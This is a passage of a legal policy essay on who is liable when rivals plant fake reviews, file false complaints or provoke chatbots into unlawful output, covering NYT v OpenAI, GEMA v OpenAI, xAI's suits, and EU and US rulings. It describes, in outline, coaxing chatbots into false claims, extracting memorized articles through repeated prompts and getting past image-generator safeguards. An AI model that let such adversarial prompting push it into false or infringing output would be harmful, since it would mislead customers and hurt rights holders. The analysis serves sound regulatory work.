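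The Verge concluded from one journalist's investigation that a rival had framed Plansky. No court ruling or public finding by Amazon supports that conclusion, but Plansky's report to Amazon makes it more believable, because a seller who had paid for praise would have little reason to draw attention to it. The case is good evidence that Amazon punished a seller over reviews he had disowned, and moderate evidence that a competitor bought them.

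Amazon had a good reason for its rule, since fake reviews mislead shoppers. Longreads' introduction to the story traced the attack on Plansky to Amazon's crackdown on fake five-star reviews, and observed that sellers quickly turn any effort to clean up the marketplace against each other. Amazon could have deleted the reviews and left the seller alone, which is roughly how Google treats spam links that point to somebody else's site. Once Amazon started suspending sellers over such reviews, a rival could get a shop closed by buying it fake five-star reviews.

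A newer case from Britain is weaker evidence. According to PPC Land's *Amazon blocks UK seller's whole account 3 days after reinstating the listing*, a group of accounts that had been complaining about a seller began claiming that his goods were counterfeit. He supplied invoices, and Amazon restored the listing within days. The same accounts then placed more orders, cancelled them within hours and left one-star feedback, some calling him a scammer. Three days after restoring the listing, Amazon suspended his entire account. This is the seller's version of events, and it does not show that a competitor was behind the orders. If he is right that the goods were genuine, the counterfeit claims were false complaints rather than planted violations, and his invoices should have settled them.

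There does not yet appear to be a proven case of a business framed with AI-generated reviews or deepfakes. But generative AI would have removed the most obvious flaw in the attack on Plansky, because a language model can write sixteen different reviews of the correct scope.

### Why nobody knows how common planting is

Nobody appears to have published a rate for planted violations, and one cannot be calculated from the statistics that platforms publish. When planting succeeds, the host removes prohibited material and records a correct decision. YouTube's abuse figures would also leave out an accurate complaint about a planted video.

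The known cases are also unusual. Facebook explained itself after half a million people lost their group and the press started asking questions. A shop with 200 customers would probably have received a standard rejection of its appeal. The public record shows that planting happens and can fool a large host, but it gives no basis for estimating what share of violations are planted.

### The New York Times and the "hacked" chatbot

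The best-documented arguments over provoked output come from copyright. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles almost word for word. OpenAI responded in February 2024 that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack" its products. In the motion, quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *OpenAI moves to dismiss New York Times suit* (2024), OpenAI's lawyers wrote that the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts and had exploited a bug with deceptive prompts that broke OpenAI's terms of use. They also wrote that nobody could obtain Times articles through ordinary use of ChatGPT, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Says New York Times ‘Hacked’ ChatGPT to Build Copyright Lawsuit* (2024).

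The Times called the accusation "as irrelevant as it is false", IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported. Its lawyers argued that typing the first words or sentences of an article had been enough to get the rest, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Refutes OpenAI’s Claim of Hacking ChatGPT Prompts* (2024).

The two accounts are less contradictory than they sound, because a very simple prompt can still fail most of the time. Somebody who prompts a model with the first line of each of 50,000 articles and gets 100 of the articles back has used simple prompts and made tens of thousands of attempts.

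The dispute also depends on what the output is supposed to prove. A chatbot can't reproduce pages of a newspaper from memory unless the model has stored them in some form, so even a heavily provoked output is good evidence that the Times's articles were in the training data, but it is poor evidence that readers use ChatGPT instead of buying the newspaper.

Deception cases will usually be harder for the complainant. Suppose a rival tells a shop's chatbot to write an advertisement falsely claiming that a heater passed a safety test. The rival supplied the falsehood, so the output shows only that the chatbot follows instructions. But if the rival asks whether the heater is safe and the chatbot invents a certificate, the rival's motive for asking hardly matters.

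In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let some of the publishers' claims proceed, partly because of the examples. Bloomberg Law's *Examples Boosted News Outlets’ OpenAI Claims, Judge Says* (2025) described hundreds of pages of examples from the Times and dozens of examples from the Daily News. The ruling did not settle the hacking accusation, because a judge deciding a motion to dismiss generally has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true.

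### Twenty million conversations

The parties then looked for better evidence in what other people had asked ChatGPT. OpenAI cannot search old conversations without first decompressing them, so the two sides agreed to test the publishers' claims about outputs on a sample. According to a court filing by OpenAI (2025), the publishers first proposed more than 1.4 billion conversations, later asked for 120 million and finally settled for 20 million. They expected between 0.001% and 0.006% of conversations to be relevant, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million.

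OpenAI wanted to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations. The publishers insisted on the whole sample, partly to rebut the claim that they had hacked the chatbot, Reuters reported in an article carried by LexisNexis. A magistrate judge sided with the publishers, and Stein upheld her order in January 2026, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The magistrate judge had found that even conversations without any of the publishers' work bear on OpenAI's fair use defense, the National Law Review reported. Drafters can apply the same logic to a deceptive chatbot, because measuring how often it misleads people requires also counting the times it doesn't.

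In October 2026, OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million conversations, and that the publishers' own experts had found similarly tiny rates, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). OpenAI's figure works out to about one reproduction per 830,000 conversations. The National Law Review puts the sample at 0.5% of OpenAI's logs, so the same rate would produce around 4,800 reproductions in the full set. A publisher could therefore object to several thousand reproductions even though an individual user would almost never see one.

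The figure comes from OpenAI's brief, and the publishers dispute that the logs are complete. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reported that they asked the court in July 2026 to punish OpenAI for allegedly deleting conversations and spending two years hiding tools that could search for their content. If the conversations OpenAI deleted were more likely to contain articles than those it kept, the real rate would be higher.

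Nearly three years after the accusation of hacking, no court has decided whether the accusation was fair. In August 2026, Stein dismissed the claims that OpenAI and Microsoft materially contributed to infringement by their users. The publishers had agreed to drop those claims against OpenAI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026). The publishers' motion for judgment without a trial covers only training, and OpenAI and Microsoft have filed motions too. All the motions were still pending in November, when Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups, according to Hendrix's *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (2026).

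### Simple prompts in Munich

A German court has come closer to defining when the user, rather than the AI company, is responsible for an output. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, sued two OpenAI companies because ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics by nine well-known authors. OpenAI argued that all of ChatGPT's output resulted from user prompts that the company could not control, according to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*.

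On November 11, 2025, the Regional Court of Munich I rejected that argument. According to Piracy Monitor's *GEMA wins against OpenAI in German music copyright lawsuit*, the court reasoned that OpenAI had selected the lyrics as training data and was responsible for its models' design and for what they memorized. Users had only entered simple prompts.

The judges did accept that responsibility can shift. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the operator could lose control of the process to a user who "provoked" an output. This is close to the distinction a drafter needs, but the court had no reason to define its exact limits because the prompts in the case were clearly simple.

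The simplicity of a prompt is also a doubtful test for a statute. A drafter who cares about harm to the public should ask whether the prompt is ordinary. Asking for the words of a song is both simple and ordinary. Typing the first two sentences of a newspaper article and waiting for the rest is just as simple, but few readers would do it unless they wanted to find out what the model had memorized. A long conversation can also be ordinary, such as when a customer spends an hour asking a sales chatbot about heaters.

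The court granted GEMA an injunction, disclosure of information and damages. It dismissed a further claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). That claim was the closest to deception, so the judgment is less useful as a guide to false statements than to copied ones. The first-instance ruling was not yet binding, and OpenAI had announced an appeal, according to HÄRTING's *GEMA wins against OpenAI*.

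### xAI sues its users

In July 2026, xAI took the argument about users further by suing one. *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualized 'deepfakes'* (Brittain, 2026) reported that the company accused a South Carolina man of breaking its terms of service by using Grok to create child sexual abuse material. Authorities had arrested him in February on charges of sexually exploiting minors. In August, xAI was also reported to have sued an Arkansas photographer, arguing that he bore full legal responsibility for images he had allegedly made from pictures of young clients (gen-ai.news, *xAI Sues Photographer, Blaming Him for Sexual Images Created With Grok*, 2026).

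At the same time, xAI was defending itself against people who blame the company (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). In one of those cases, a Wyoming woman alleges that Grok generated thousands of abusive images from a childhood photograph of her (Mullick, 2026, *Woman sues xAI over Grok-generated abuse images*).

These users allegedly wanted the images and were not trying to harm xAI. But the cases show where a defense based on the user's effort should stop. If a rival coaxes a false product claim out of a chatbot in a private conversation, nobody is deceived unless somebody passes the claim on, but an abusive image of a real child harms that child no matter who asked for it or why. A contract between xAI and its users also cannot take away the rights of a victim who never signed it.

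A company that encourages a use of its AI has a weak claim that its users alone are to blame for it. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) notes that Elon Musk promoted the trend of using Grok to undress people in pictures. But Texas gives AI developers a defense when someone else misuses their system. Reporters covering xAI's suits in July and August described no ruling on who is responsible.

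### Account history and timing

The most useful evidence of a planted violation is usually the history of the accounts involved. A host can see when an account joined, what it had posted before, and whether it shares a device, an internet connection or a payment card with the account that complained. In the British Amazon case, the seller noticed that the accounts placing orders had also complained about him. Amazon was much better placed than he was to find out who owned them.

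However, account history may not show who is behind fake reviews. Sellers who secretly buy praise for their own shops also use unfamiliar accounts, so a page full of reviews from new users could be the work of the seller or of someone trying to frame them. Evidence that connects the reviews to the complainant is much more informative than evidence that they are fake. A record of what the target did before the complaint also helps. If Plansky's report to Amazon was on file, a reviewer there could have found it before suspending him.

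Timing is easier to check. Someone who plants material knows where it is and wants it reported before the target deletes it, while a genuine visitor may take days to find it. But a quick complaint is weaker evidence of planting than it seems.

Even if people who plant material complain much faster than others, most quick complaints can still be honest. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of complaints concern planted material, that 60% of those arrive within ten minutes of the posting, and that only 3% of other complaints arrive that fast. Out of 10,000 complaints, 60 quick ones would come from planters and 297 from honest people. Only 17% of the quick complaints would be setups, so a host that ignored them all would be wrong about five times out of six.

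A quick complaint is stronger evidence of a setup when account history also links the complainant to the poster. Suppose the complainant's account shares a device with the account that posted the material in 30% of planted cases and 0.1% of honest ones, regardless of timing. Then, on average, 18 of the 60 quick planters and 0.3 of the 297 honest complainants would match. A quick complaint with a matching device would be a setup about 98% of the time. The host would still miss the other 42 quick planters and everyone who waited an hour before complaining. A drafter can reasonably let a quick complaint trigger a check of the accounts, but should not let it decide the case.

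A target cannot run these checks because it sees only user names. A rule that requires the target to prove sabotage without giving it access to the host's records would help almost nobody. To protect honest complainants, the host could disclose whether the accounts match without naming their owners.

### Prompt logs and ordinary prompts

For provoked violations, the equivalent of account history is the complete record of the conversation. A screenshot of a chatbot's false claim does not show whether the user told it twenty messages earlier to pretend that the heater was certified. It also does not show how many attempts failed, so one false answer in five attempts looks the same as one in 50,000.

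A useful log would therefore include every message from the start of the conversation, any standing instructions the user had set, the date, the version of the system and every failed attempt. The complainant can supply this without exposing anybody else's conversations. In the Times case, OpenAI objected that the publishers were shielding their own chatbot logs while demanding those of its users, according to TagTeam's *Judge Orders OpenAI To Give Lawyers 20 Million Private Chats*. Those logs may not have been the ones behind the exhibits, and journalists have good reasons to protect their work. But a complainant who submits an output as evidence has little reason to hide how it was obtained. A developer that keeps its own copy can check whether anybody has edited the log.

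The complainant's log shows how hard it was to get the output, but not how often other people receive something similar. The developer's logs can show that, but preparing them takes money and can put users' privacy at risk. OpenAI had to unpack 20 million conversations and remove personal details, and it warned that this does not guarantee anonymity. In 2006, reporters identified a woman from search records that AOL had released without names. A small company could not easily afford to process its logs this way, and its customers might not want it to.

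Rerunning ordinary prompts is cheaper. An independent tester asks the system typical customer questions, repeating each one many times in fresh conversations, and counts the false answers. Rarer problems require more runs.

| How often the system gives the false answer | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once | False answers per million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | 10,000 |
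| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 100 |
| 1 in 830,000, the rate OpenAI reported for verbatim articles | About 2.5 million | About 1 |

A regulator who ran 300 tests and found no violations could therefore conclude that the problem probably affects fewer than one conversation in 100, but not that it doesn't exist. A chatbot that makes a false claim about a heater once in 1,000 conversations would pass that test 74% of the time, and would still mislead 1,000 customers out of a million. For rare failures, a drafter has to choose between examining the developer's logs and accepting that some real violations will look like provoked ones.

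The test also has to use the version of the system that the complainant prompted. OpenAI promised in 2024 to fix the bug that it accused the Times of exploiting. A prompt that worked before such a fix may fail afterwards, so its failure would not show that the complainant had cheated. If the developer no longer has the old version, the only evidence left may be the complainant's dated log and the developer's records from that week.

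## Choosing what must be proved before a host or developer is liable

A rival can manufacture a publication or a notice far more easily than it can manufacture another company's intent. The choice of liability trigger therefore determines how hard the rule is for rivals to exploit and which honest victims go uncompensated.

The choice of what must be proved directly affects a small forum that a rival fills with fake reviews, because the forum is the host. It also affects businesses that the law never mentions, such as sellers on a marketplace. If the marketplace fears liability, it may remove a seller's listings even though nobody has sued the seller.

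### Publication and the duty to check in advance

Under strict liability, the victim of a deepfake has to prove only that the service published it and that it was unlawful. No other trigger is as good for victims, but it is just as good for a rival who planted the material, because the rival can prove the same two facts. The host is liable even if it acted honestly and removed the material quickly. A rival who provokes a chatbot into making a false claim can exploit the rule almost as easily, since a screenshot is enough to prove the violation, however many attempts failed. A false complaint is harder to win with in court, where the complainant has to prove that the material is unlawful. But a host that cannot plead ignorance has good reason to remove the material before disputing the complaint.

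European law has moved close to this trigger for one class of material. On December 2, 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *Russmedia* on an advertisement that an unknown person had placed on a Romanian marketplace in August 2018. The advertisement falsely offered a woman's sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number, according to the CJEU's press release *Data protection* (2025). The marketplace's owner, Russmedia, took it down within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A court awarded her €7,000, but an appeal court reversed that decision because it considered Russmedia a mere host. The next court up then asked the CJEU for guidance.

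The CJEU based its answer on data protection in *X mod Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025, Danish text). It reasoned that a claim about someone's sex life is sensitive personal data even if it is false, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits anyone from publishing such data without the person's explicit consent, apart from a few exceptions. That duty binds every "controller", meaning anyone who helps decide why and how the data are used.

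Russmedia had not written the advertisement and did not know it was false. The judges still considered it a controller alongside the advertiser, because its terms let it copy, change and pass on advertisements for its own commercial ends, and because it ran the marketplace that made them public. It had also made the abuse easier by accepting anonymous advertisers. A controller must be able to show that consent exists, so Russmedia should have identified advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and checked that the advertiser was the person described. The hosting exemption does not excuse a failure to do this. Removing the advertisement within an hour was therefore too late, although the Romanian court still has to decide the woman's claim.

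A critique on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2025) argued that the CJEU had replaced notice and takedown with liability from the moment of publication. That is nearly true for a site that checks nothing, but the judges required measures appropriate to the risk, which is less than a guarantee that no unlawful advertisement will get through. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) also points out that the ruling does not make a site strictly liable when others copy its advertisements.

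The ruling has other limits. The GDPR protects people, so a furniture maker cannot use it against a fake review of its chairs. The duty to check in advance concerns sensitive data, and the hosting exemption still covers claims on other legal grounds. Woods adds that the CJEU relied on wording in the E-Commerce Directive of 2000 that the Digital Services Act (DSA) does not repeat. A LexBlog commentary urges caution about drawing wider lessons from such a severe breach of privacy. But many services, as Woods observes, have terms as broad as Russmedia's and allow anonymous posts, which means many of them could be controllers too. Verfassungsblog's *Judicial De-Simplification* (2025) reports that within weeks of the ruling, readers were split between broad and narrow interpretations.

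Requiring identification before posting makes it harder and more expensive for a rival to plant unlawful content, and it leaves a trail. It also burdens the site and people with honest reasons for anonymity. Filtering creates work for the site too. Suppose a marketplace receives a million advertisements a month, 100 of which are unlawful, and its filter catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The filter would stop 95 unlawful advertisements and 9,999 lawful ones. Checking them all at three minutes each would take about 500 hours, or roughly three full-time employees. A large marketplace can afford that, but a small one may reject everything the filter flags.

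Five unlawful advertisements would still get through, and a rival can make sure its own is among them by testing different wordings. The marketplace would be liable for all five under strict liability but not under a duty to take reasonable measures, which is a good reason to prefer that duty where a drafter wants marketplaces to check advertisements in advance.

### Coyote System: when ranking counts as control

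*Russmedia* left the hosting exemption in place for most unlawful material. On June 16, 2026, the CJEU narrowed the exemption itself in *WebGroup Czech Republic and Coyote System* (joined cases C-188/24 and C-190/24). Coyote System, a French company that relays drivers' warnings about roadside checks to other drivers, was challenging a decree that let the authorities ban such warnings for a limited time and area.

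To qualify for the exemption, a host must have neither knowledge of its users' information nor control over it. *Information society services* (2026), the CJEU's press release on the ruling, states that a service exercises control if it uses an algorithm to determine under what conditions, how and in what order the information appears. Such a service loses the exemption even if the process is automated and nobody at the company ever saw the information, because knowledge and control are independent tests, as ACA-Europe's *Monthly Case Law Digest June 2026* (2026) explains. Categorizing and indexing information alone do not count as control. *Derogations from the principle of supervision in the home Member State* (García Vidal, 2026) notes a further condition, that the algorithm must work in the interest of the operator or its service. A service that loses the exemption also loses its protection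 against general monitoring duties, according to Simkins' *Algorithmic control over user uploads can remove hosting safe harbour* (2026).

Almost every large platform ranks what its users post. The digital-rights group EFF objects that the ruling could therefore remove protection from most of them and push them to take down lawful speech. It argues that control should mean control over the content itself, and that in an earlier case, *YouTube and Cyando*, the CJEU assumed that a platform that ranks and recommends videos could still qualify for protection. EFF concedes that Coyote's service was unusual. The company combined drivers' reports into what the court's Advocate General, an adviser to the judges, called a new "information layer".

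National courts could use that concession to limit the ruling, but its wording is general, and a drafter should not count on them doing so. Wesley Horion, a lawyer quoted in Lexgo's *Online platforms responsible for content selected by algorithms* (2026), expects the same unlawful item to have different consequences depending on whether a platform stored it neutrally or promoted it. His colleague Clare Francis warns that marketplaces may respond with higher fees and fewer sellers.

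A rival might plant fifty fake reviews on a furniture site whose software puts the "most helpful" reviews at the top. After *Coyote System*, the site may lose the hosting exemption for reviews that nobody has complained about. That loss alone does not make the site liable, because claimants still have to show liability and harm, as a commentary from Edge Hill University notes. If the law that creates the liability requires only publication, the site is liable for the rival's fake reviews. If it requires fault, the site is probably not liable. Drafters of national laws in Europe should therefore state what triggers liability in the liability rule itself, rather than rely on the exemption to do so.

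### Notice

The best-known argument against liability on notice comes from a case that resembles *Russmedia*. In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person used America Online (AOL) to advertise T-shirts that joked about the attack, and told buyers to call Kenneth Zeran in Seattle, who had nothing to do with the shirts. At worst, he received an abusive call about every two minutes. He complained to AOL, but more messages appeared, and he sued the company for removing them too slowly.

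In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Section 230 barred Kenneth Zeran's claim over allegedly defamatory messages, even though AOL knew about them. The judges reasoned that if notice created liability, each complaint would force a host to investigate quickly, make a legal judgment and decide whether to risk a lawsuit. Since a host would face liability for leaving material up but not for taking it down, it would usually take it down. Anyone who disliked a post could send a notice, which would give third parties "a no-cost means to create the basis for future lawsuits".

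A simple calculation supports the court's prediction. A host that is thinking only about money keeps a post if

p × L < V

where p is the chance that the complaint is valid, L is what the host pays if it wrongly keeps the post, and V is what the post earns. Take a post that earns the host $5 and a fine of $53,088, the maximum per violation under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The host should remove the post whenever p exceeds 0.0094%, or about one chance in 10,600. Even if only one wrong refusal in a hundred led to a fine, the threshold would be just 0.94%. The host would have to be more than 99% sure that a complaint was false before ignoring it, and finding out would probably cost more than $5.

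Real hosts do not always behave like this. Germany's NetzDG threatened much larger fines, yet Facebook, YouTube and Twitter still rejected most complaints made under it. One likely reason is that the German authorities aimed their fines at failing complaint systems rather than single wrong decisions. A drafter can do the same by attaching the fine to a pattern of unreasonable refusals, which greatly reduces L for any one complaint.

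The argument against *Zeran* is that immunity left Kenneth Zeran without a remedy. He could not hold AOL liable, and he said that AOL's poor records had made it impossible to identify the person who posted the messages. AOL knew about the problem and could have fixed it more cheaply than anyone else. Justice Clarence Thomas argued in a 2020 statement that the text of Section 230 does not clearly protect companies that knowingly distribute unlawful material. Tuchtfeld (2023), in *Be Careful What You Wish For*, points out that European hosts have had to act when they know about unlawful content since 2000. This is evidence that hosts can survive such a rule, but it does not show that lawful posts stay up under it.

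The court's argument holds for uploaders whose lawful posts are removed, and the reply holds for people harmed by unlawful posts. The dispute also depends on notices taking no effort to send, and a law can change that by requiring evidence and a verified identity. If the host may also refuse a weak complaint without penalty, a rule that makes hosts liable after notice becomes much harder to abuse.

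Planted violations show a different weakness. A notice trigger keeps the host fairly safe, because it can delete the fake reviews when somebody reports them. The rival loses a few reviews and the host loses an hour of work. But if the host also counts the reviews against a seller's account, as Amazon did in the rifle scopes case, the seller is still harmed after they are deleted. A notice should therefore be able to establish that material exists, but not who posted it.

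Notice-based liability is hard to apply to AI developers. When someone reports that a chatbot has invented a safety certificate, there is usually no stored item to remove, because the chatbot writes a new answer for each customer. If the developer blocks one sentence, the chatbot can still produce the same falsehood in other words. A useful notice would have to describe a repeatable fault and give the prompts that reveal it.

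### Knowledge

A knowledge trigger makes liability depend on the defendant's state of mind, so an adversary has to do more than send a letter to establish it. How much more depends on whether the law requires actual or constructive knowledge.

Requiring proof of actual knowledge protects hosts well against planting, because an honest host does not know about the material until someone reports it. But it also rewards hosts for not looking. To try to correct this, EU courts hearing claims for damages ask whether the host knew of facts from which a diligent business should have realized that an offer was unlawful. The CJEU developed this test, a form of constructive knowledge, in L'Oréal v eBay, and it covers a marketplace that ignores obvious signs of fraud.

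A careless definition of knowledge can also put hosts that employ reviewers at greater risk of liability than hosts that don't. EFF complains that in *AGCOM v Google Ireland*, a later EU case about YouTube creators who share in advertising revenue, the CJEU appears to have inferred specific knowledge of illegal content from YouTube's reviews of creators' eligibility. RPC's *The hosting defence* concludes that, in practice, what a review team learns counts as the platform's knowledge.

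In 1995, a New York court treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the next year in part to remove that penalty for moderating. A drafter who wants liability to depend on knowledge can avoid the same penalty with one sentence stating that a voluntary review does not by itself prove knowledge of everything the reviewer had access to.

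A rival can exploit a constructive knowledge standard by filing false complaints. If a shop receives a hundred of them and an unlawful item later turns up there, the rival can argue that the host should have known. To prevent this, the law has to base liability on what a reasonable host would have found by examining the complaints, and give their number little weight.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put a similar standard into its 2024 rule on fake reviews, which took effect that October. The rule forbids businesses to write, create or sell reviews, including AI-generated ones, by people who do not exist or never used the product. A business also breaks the rule if it buys reviews of its own products that it knew or should have known were fake. To collect a civil penalty, the FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was prohibited, or that the circumstances fairly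 imply it knew.

The rule is more lenient toward hosts. A website that merely displays reviews submitted by consumers does not violate the ban on buying fake reviews, even if it should have known they were fake. Hosts therefore have little reason to delete honest reviews for fear of liability. However, this protection may leave consumers with no one to sue when the seller of the reviews is abroad and nobody can identify the buyer.

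The rule applies to sellers who buy reviews, not to those who merely benefit from them, so it helps protect sellers when a rival plants praise on their pages. The FTC would need a payment, a message to a vendor or some other link to the seller. The rival who ordered the praise has broken the rule, which also bans paying for reviews on condition that they are positive or negative. But a marketplace can still suspend the seller under its own terms, as Amazon did to Zac Plansky, so a legislator who wants to protect sellers has to limit private penalties as well as public ones.

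The FTC was less successful when it applied similar principles to an AI developer. In 2024 it accused Rytr, a writing service, of helping customers deceive people because its review tool turned a few words into detailed reviews containing invented facts. Two of the five commissioners dissented, objecting that the case punished the company for what users might do with its tool. The FTC set the resulting order aside in December 2025. The dissenters' objection was reasonable, since a rival can make almost any general writing tool produce a fake review. The FTC would have had a stronger case if it had shown how often ordinary customers asked for fake reviews and what the company knew about it.

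A drafter also has to specify what a developer must know to be liable for a chatbot's false statements. Nobody at the company reads most answers, so requiring knowledge of the particular statement would protect the developer almost completely. Requiring only knowledge that chatbots sometimes make things up would give almost no protection, because every developer knows that.

In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI partly because the radio host Mark Walters had not shown that the company was negligent. ChatGPT had invented an embezzlement accusation against Walters when a journalist asked it about a lawsuit. The journalist soon found that the accusation was false and did not publish it. The ruling seems right for an error that deceived nobody, but it would be harder to accept if thousands of people had received the same accusation and believed it.

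A workable "should have known" standard would cover falsehoods that the developer would have found by testing ordinary prompts, whether it skipped those tests or ignored the results. If a rival needed 50,000 attempts to get a false claim, the developer could reasonably have missed it. Protecting developers in such cases would also leave a customer harmed by a rare falsehood uncompensated.

### Intent

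The US Supreme Court's decision in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* on March 25, 2026 shows how much protection an intent requirement gives. Over about two years, MarkMonitor, a monitoring company hired by Sony, sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices identifying subscribers who were allegedly infringing copyright, according to Heitner Legal's *Supreme Court Draws a Line on Contributory Infringement in Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026). A jury found Cox liable and awarded $1 billion. An appeals court threw out the amount in 2024 but upheld a finding of contributory infringement, meaning liability for helping others infringe. The Supreme Court reversed that finding.

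In *Cox v. Sony*, the Supreme Court majority held that a provider is liable for its users' infringement "only if it intended that the provided service be used for infringement" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*). Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music* explains that a copyright owner can prove that intent in only two ways: by showing that the provider actively induced infringement, for example by encouraging it, or that it sold a service tailored to infringement. Continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing is not enough to make a provider liable.

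Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but not with the majority's reasons, according to Patently-O's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026). AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) reports that she would have kept the older test of material contribution and left room for other forms of liability for helping a wrongdoer. Her objection is stronger for deception than for internet access. Suppose a company knows that a customer is using its voice-cloning service to impersonate a bank, and continues to serve him. A rule copied from *Cox* would not hold the company liable, because it has not encouraged the fraud and the service has many lawful uses, but a rule against knowingly giving substantial help to a specific fraud would.

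The intent trigger makes false complaints almost useless, since no number of letters can prove that the recipient wanted its users to break the law. It also weakens the threat behind a copyright notice. A host that ignores a valid notice still loses its safe harbor, but that loss matters less now that *Cox* has made contributory claims harder to win. Hosts will probably keep answering notices anyway, because they store copies, which internet providers do not, and may face other kinds of copyright claims. Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* identifies possible effects on social media platforms and generative AI services, which later cases will have to settle.

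Planted violations are a little more dangerous because a rival can create evidence that points to intent. If a rival posts sixteen fake five-star reviews for a shop, the shop appears to benefit, and a court that infers intent from benefit will wrongly conclude that the shop intended the violation. The drafter should require evidence of something the defendant did, such as an order, a payment or an instruction.

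When the law requires proof of intent, claims based on provoked violations also usually fail, because a chatbot's invented certificate does not show that anyone at the company meant to deceive. Honest victims do badly for the same reason. A customer who buys an unsafe heater on a chatbot's advice cannot prove intent, even if the company released the chatbot after almost no testing. Texas's AI act will have the same problem because its main prohibitions require intent.

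### When the service's own AI wrote the material

So far, hosts have been protected because someone else supplied the material. That reason does not apply when the company's own AI generated it, and American courts have not settled whether Section 230 still does.

Senator Ron Wyden, who co-wrote Section 230, has argued that it does not cover what generative AI produces. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a 2023 hearing, although his remark is not binding. Companies can answer that the text depends on the user's prompt and on writing by millions of other people. A 2008 Ninth Circuit ruling about the housing website Roommates.com helps to sort the cases. It held that a service loses its immunity if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful.

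If a seller knowingly types a false claim that a heater has passed a safety test and asks an AI tool to improve the wording, the seller supplied the illegal claim. If the seller types only "write an advertisement for my heater" and the tool adds the false claim, the tool supplied it, and calling the company behind the tool a host would be misleading. The same distinction protects the company when a rival provokes a violation by dictating the lie. Drafters don't have to wait for the courts and can make a company liable for false facts its system adds if it knew or should have known about them.

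The distinction works less well for sexual images of real people, where the user asks for the image and the tool creates the harm. Minnesota's 2026 ban on nudification tools, which xAI has sued to block, raises this problem. Section 230 overrides inconsistent state laws, so whether the ban survives depends partly on whether a court treats a fake nude as information provided by the user or by the developer. The developer's system generates a body that was not in the original photograph, which is a strong reason to treat the image as the developer's. Free-speech objections to the ban would remain even if a court agreed.

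A Minnesota bill, as introduced in 2025, provided for civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. Under such a rule, a rival who got past a general image generator's safeguards twenty times could in theory expose the generator's developer to $10 million in penalties. But an intent requirement that covered only encouraging unlawful use would miss a company that quietly sells an undressing app.

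The second route in *Cox* suggests a solution. Strict liability suits a tool whose main function is to undress people without their consent, because the tool is tailored to the violation. A rival who gets the app to produce such an image has only used it as intended, and shutting it down ends no lawful use. For a general image generator, the drafter can require reasonable safeguards and make the developer liable if ordinary attempts get past them or if the company encouraged people to make such images. In every case, the victim should be able to have the image removed, whoever typed the prompt.

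### Matching the trigger to the defendant

A rule can require a host to take down a sexual deepfake after a well-supported notice, but make damages or fines depend on what the host knew and how it responded. This gives the victim the most urgent remedy and leaves a competitor with much less to gain from planting material on the host's service.

The table rates each trigger as if the law used it alone, without procedural safeguards. The ratings are judgments based on the cases and arithmetic above, not measured rates.

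| Liability trigger | False complaint | Planted violation | Provoked violation | Honest victims who lose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication (strict liability) | Moderate risk: hard to win in court, but hosts remove material out of caution | Very high risk: the planted material proves the case | Very high risk: one output proves the case | Few, apart from users whose lawful posts hosts refuse |
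| Duty to check in advance | Moderate risk: hosts may reject whatever looks doubtful | Moderate risk: identity checks deter planting, but some material gets through | Moderate risk: depends on whether the tests use ordinary prompts | People harmed despite reasonable checks, and people who need anonymity |
| Notice | Very high risk: a letter creates the liability | Low risk for a host that removes quickly, high for a seller whose account it then closes | Moderate risk: the developer may have no item to remove | People harmed before the notice arrives |
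| Actual knowledge | Moderate risk: a detailed notice may count as knowledge | Low risk until someone reports the material | Low risk, unless a report counts as knowledge of every later output | People harmed by hosts or developers that avoid looking |
| Constructive knowledge | Moderate risk: many false reports can resemble warning signs | Moderate risk: obvious fakes may count against the host | Low risk if the standard is ordinary testing | People harmed by rare or well-hidden deception |
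| Intent | Very low risk | Low risk, if benefit alone cannot prove intent | Very low risk | Most people harmed by careless companies |

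## The complaint procedure: who may complain, what they must show and how fast the host must act

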